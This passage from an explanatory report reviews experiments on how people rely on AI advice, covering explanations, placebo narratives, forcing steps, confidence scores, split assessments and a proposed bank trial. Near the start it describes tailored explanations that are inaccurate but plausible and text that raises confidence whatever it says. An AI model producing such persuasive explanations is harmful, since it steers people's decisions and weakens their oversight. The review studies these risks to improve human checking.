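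Software can also tailor an explanation to its reader. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, warn that adjusting explanations to match people's own decision criteria can steer their decisions, especially when the adjustments are inaccurate but plausible. This could sway people like the Portuguese employment counsellors, who became more confident when the model's reasons agreed with their beliefs.

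### Text with no useful content

The content of an explanation may hardly matter if any text makes advice seem better founded. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. A language model turned each forecast's feature attributions into a narrative, and a judge then estimated how far off the forecast was.

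Judges who saw the attributions and the forecasting model's past performance chose the right error range 41.7% of the time. Judges who also saw the narrative were right 39.2% of the time, a difference that could be chance. In a separate control experiment, the researchers used placebo text, which looks like an explanation but carries no useful information. They concluded that text raised confidence whatever it contained. When they altered the inputs to make the forecasts unreliable, narratives seemed to make judges less likely to notice.

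However, all 2,730 judgements came from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the language models that also wrote the narratives, and not from human readers. The results are directly relevant to a company that uses one language model to check another's explanations. They only suggest a hypothesis about nurses or loan evaluators, which researchers could test at little expense by giving some operators placebo text.

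### Where written reasons helped

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues is more favourable to written explanations. Explanations raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points for participants who otherwise saw only the AI's overall advice, and by 3.8 points for those who also saw the two separate assessments. The experiment found no reliable difference between the two gains.

They count this as more appropriate reliance, but warn that explanations, like the separate assessments, increased adherence whether or not the advice was correct. The gains therefore depended on the model usually being right.

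Persuasion is also not automatic. Penda Health's clinical officers often left good advice unused even though each alert came with a written rationale.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* gives the clearest case of written reasons helping people catch errors. Explanations raised only confidence in its visual puzzles, but the researchers also tested 80 people on logic questions from the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers chose questions so that it was right 60% of the time. In the table, "errors corrected" means that the participant rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one.

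| | Right advice followed | Errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with the model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People given ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to outperform the model. In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, people given written explanations corrected 16.2% of the errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI support, although the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

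A logic question contains everything a person needs to check an explanation of the answer, so a careful reader can notice when the explanation relies on a premise that isn't in the question. A description of a visual pattern is harder to check against the picture, and a judgement that a health proposal lacks originality gives the reader almost nothing to check.

The logic result needs repeating with more people. Each group had only 20 participants, who saw four wrong answers each, so the difference between the first and last rows is 38 of 80 errors corrected against 22 of 80. Even with the best explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the errors. ChatGPT-5 is newer than the GPT-4 that MIT Solve used, so clearer reasoning may account for some of the difference between the two experiments.

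Relevant knowledge may also help people test an argument. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay people judged medical images with AI advice. Explanations did more harm than good in some situations, but the physicians resisted misleading ones better than the lay participants. Without a physician's knowledge of the condition to check the stated reasons against, a lay reader has to judge mostly by how convincing the explanation sounds.

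## Other ways to make reliance more selective

Staff who can't test a model's reasons may still catch its mistakes if they have already formed their own view of the case. A company can therefore ask them to decide before they see the recommendation. It can also change what else appears on the screen, or how it treats people who override the model. Like an explanation, each of these measures makes reliance more selective only if it reduces how often staff follow wrong advice by more than it reduces how often they follow right advice.

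### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them online with 199 people. Participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from photographs of meals and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

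Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice followed | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

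These figures imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% with a forcing step. People did become more selective, following much less of the wrong advice and only slightly less of the right advice. But right advice was three times as common, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so making a first judgement may work no better than a 30-second wait.

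Participants found the forcing steps more complex, and they resisted wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit was clearest among people who enjoy demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, they found the best replacement for the right ingredient 2% of the time without a forcing step and 11% with one. For everyone else, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

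*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports an online experiment in which trainee teachers in China chose a teaching plan and a rationale for each of 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the AI's recommendations were wrong. When the advice was wrong, the odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times as high for trainees who had answered before seeing it as for those who hadn't. When the advice was right, their odds were 18% lower, but this difference could be due to chance.

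If both effects are real, the benefit depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose trainees who see the advice first are right 40% of the time when the model is wrong and 70% of the time when it is right. Making their own judgement first would change these figures to about 56% and 66%. Overall accuracy would rise only if the model were right less than about 80% of the time.

Asking professionals to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's may make them less willing to agree with it, even when it is right. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

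Forcing steps can also fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people using AI for writing missed fewer errors with a step about assumptions than with one about what-if questions, but neither result differed significantly from the result with no step.

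### Showing the model's confidence

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only in the few cases where they are likely to improve decisions. A model's confidence scores could help identify those cases if the scores are accurate. Suppose a loan model is 95% confident on 800 applications and correct on 760 of them, and 70% confident on another 200 and correct on 140. An evaluator who closely checks only those 200 will review 60 of the model's 100 errors. Most of the 200 recommendations are still correct, so the evaluator should override one only when their own judgement is more reliable. The other 40 errors come with high confidence, which may make them harder to catch.

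Laboratory results on showing people the AI's confidence are mixed. In the meal experiment, one design without a forcing step showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, and participants did no better than with the explanation alone. In the small experiment with law school admission questions, people who saw ChatGPT-5's probabilities corrected more of its errors but also followed less of its right advice. Mishra and colleagues cite other experiments in which seeing how likely the advice was to be correct helped people tell right advice from wrong.

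A general warning is less useful for making reliance selective, because a general error rate doesn't show which recommendation to reject. Vicente and Matute did find, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, that emphasising an AI's risk of error countered its influence in medical decision tasks more than emphasising its accuracy did.

### Splitting the recommendation into parts

A company can also show staff the separate signals behind a recommendation so they can look for conflicts. In the used-car experiment, these signals were an assessment of the photographs and an assessment of the specifications. The table shows how people's decisions changed when the two assessments agreed and when they conflicted.

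| | Overall advice only | With separate assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agreed: right advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Assessments agreed: wrong advice overridden | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments conflicted: right advice followed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Assessments conflicted: wrong advice overridden | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When the assessments agreed, people made fewer productive overrides. Their share of correct decisions was still 3.8 percentage points higher with this mostly accurate model. The same changes in behaviour would have made them less accurate with a model that was right less than about 58% of the time.

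Participants may have treated the two assessments as independent opinions, although both came from the same language model and could share its mistakes. They made no use of conflicts, perhaps because nothing on the screen explained what a conflict meant. The Chinese loan evaluators overrode a model more accurately when its reasons contradicted each other, but they were professionals with far more information to check.

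Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict. That would avoid the false reassurance, but it would help people catch errors only if conflicts predict errors. The experiment was designed so that conflicts did not predict errors, so a company would first need to check its own records for that relationship.

### Reasons for overrides and workers' forecasts

Hospital decision-support systems that made doctors justify each override were more likely to succeed, but the extra work can discourage overrides that would improve decisions. A bank could instead ask for reasons on a random sample of decisions, including those where the evaluator followed the model. Disagreeing with the model would then take no more work than agreeing, though this might weaken the pressure that made the requirement effective.

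Another approach is to build staff knowledge into the model. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* tested this in a field experiment at a company that runs drinks vending machines around Tokyo. An algorithm chose each machine's products every week and learned from the sales. It increased revenue in simulations. In the field it did not, because most workers ignored it, according to a research summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023). The main reason they gave was the extra work, according to an earlier summary (HKUST, 2022).

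In one version, workers predicted the sales of new products and the algorithm used these predictions as starting values. For example, if a worker expects a new tea to sell 30 cans a week, the algorithm might count that prediction as two weeks of data. After four weeks of actual sales averaging 24 cans, its estimate would be (2 × 30 + 4 × 24) / 6 = 26 cans a week.

Workers were slightly more willing to follow the algorithm when it used their forecasts. The best performers were especially likely to ignore the original advice, but more likely than others to follow the version that used their forecasts. The experiment does not show whether workers became more selective. Their forecasts may have improved the recommendations, or just moved them closer to what the workers already wanted to do.

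Advice that people accept more often doesn't always lead to better results. Lee and Sinchaisri's *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which 1,011 people managed a virtual kitchen after its best cook had left. An algorithm advised letting a slow server cook twice, while earlier players' most common tip was to let the server cook once. Adoption was 83% to 88% for the players' tip and 24% to 48% for the algorithm's. But 19% of those who received the algorithm's tip found the best solution in the final round, compared with fewer than 1% of everyone else.

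### When a better model reduces effort

A more accurate AI can also discourage checking. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a theoretical model in which a recruiter checks an AI's recommendation only when it is likely enough to be wrong to justify the effort. Suppose that threshold is a 20% chance of error. The recruiter will check an AI that is right 75% of the time but accept the advice of one that is right 85% of the time. If checking always reveals the truth, the recruiter will make no mistakes with the less accurate AI and will be wrong 15% of the time with the more accurate one.

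Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing website. They decided which applicants for a software job had strong enough maths skills for an interview. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so each applicant's real maths score was available. He randomly assigned each recruiter either an AI of known accuracy or no AI. The table's figures for each AI are its estimated effect added to the average for recruiters without one.

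| AI accuracy | Recommendations followed | Right decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | not applicable | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the 85%-accurate AI. The two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by one point, which could easily be chance. On a scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI did better, but the difference was only borderline significant.

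*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a book by Ethan Mollick which says, in describing Dell'Acqua's study, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. Dell'Acqua's estimates slightly favour the recruiters with high-quality AI.

A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the more accurate AI would have been right about 85% of the time, ten percentage points more often than recruiters in either group. Many of the recruiters' overrides were harmful, contrary to the theory's assumption that people check the AI's recommendations perfectly.

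The figures in the table also imply that recruiters followed the 85% AI's advice 78% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. For the 75% AI, the rates were 69% and 5%. This suggests that recruiters relied more selectively on the weaker AI, but 5% is hard to believe when recruiters without AI were wrong about 28% of applications. The weaker AI's errors may have been unusually obvious, or the statistical adjustments may make this calculation unreliable.

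The weaker AI mainly helped experienced recruiters, who gained 3.1 percentage points over similar recruiters without AI, while less experienced ones gained 0.4. With the near-perfect AI, experienced recruiters gained 10.9 points and less experienced ones gained 16.8. The experienced recruiters' independence was useful only when the AI made mistakes they could correct.

### Practice with the model's mistakes

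All of Dell'Acqua's recruiters practised on 12 applications before the scored part of the task, and learned after each one whether they were right. Those who had an AI used it on eight of the 12. Since everyone practised, the experiment can't show whether practice helped. A company could choose practice cases that the model gets wrong, so that staff learn what its mistakes look like. This would take training time, and staff might become too suspicious of the model if they saw mostly errors.

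People may not learn from an AI's mistakes even when they see evidence of them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians struggled to learn from treatment results that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The researchers had not told them whether the AI was experimental or validated, and think the physicians probably assumed it was free of errors. Trainers could prevent that assumption by telling trainees that some of the practice advice is wrong.

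### A test for one organisation

A bank could test explanations against one of these alternatives on its own staff. Suppose it has 180 loan evaluators and a model that is right 90% of the time.

1. The bank randomly divides the evaluators into three groups of 60. One sees only the recommendation, another also sees the reasons, and the third sees no reasons but must record a decision first. Training, targets and override rules are the same for everyone.
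2. Over three months, each evaluator also assesses 40 old applications mixed in with their ordinary work. Auditors already know the right decision for each, and the model is wrong about ten. Evaluators know that the bank runs such checks but can't tell which files are old.
3. The bank calculates how often each group follows right and wrong advice on the audited files, and how long each file takes.
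4. Two years later, it compares profit per application on the ordinary files, counting each refusal as zero.

Each group makes 600 decisions on wrong advice, more than the about 385 needed to detect a moderate improvement if all decisions were independent. If differences between evaluators account for 5% of the variation, the bank needs 385 × (1 + 9 × 0.05), or about 560 decisions per group.

The ten errors should be ones the model actually made. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly changed 30% of an AI's breast cancer ratings by one category. Changing outputs this way produces enough errors to study, but if the bank altered a recommendation, the model's real reasons would no longer match it, and evaluators might notice a mismatch that would never occur in ordinary work.

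The audited files contain more errors than usual, so the bank has to adjust the results to reflect the model's normal accuracy. The table shows two possible results for the group given reasons.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy with a 90% accurate model | Accuracy with a 70% accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 85% | 50% | 81.5% | 74.5% |
| Reasons make evaluators more selective | 88% | 40% | 85.2% | 79.6% |
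| Reasons only persuade | 90% | 55% | 85.5% | 76.5% |

At the model's normal accuracy, persuasion looks slightly better than selective reliance, but the more selective evaluators would do better if a recession made the model less accurate. All three groups fall short of the 90% the model achieves alone, so the bank might ask evaluators to review only the files where they are likely to improve the decision.

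Evaluators may read the reasons carefully at first and later ignore them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments on this kind of change. The bank could spread the audited files evenly over the three months and compare the first month with the last. If the benefit has disappeared by the last month, a higher profit two years later probably has another cause.
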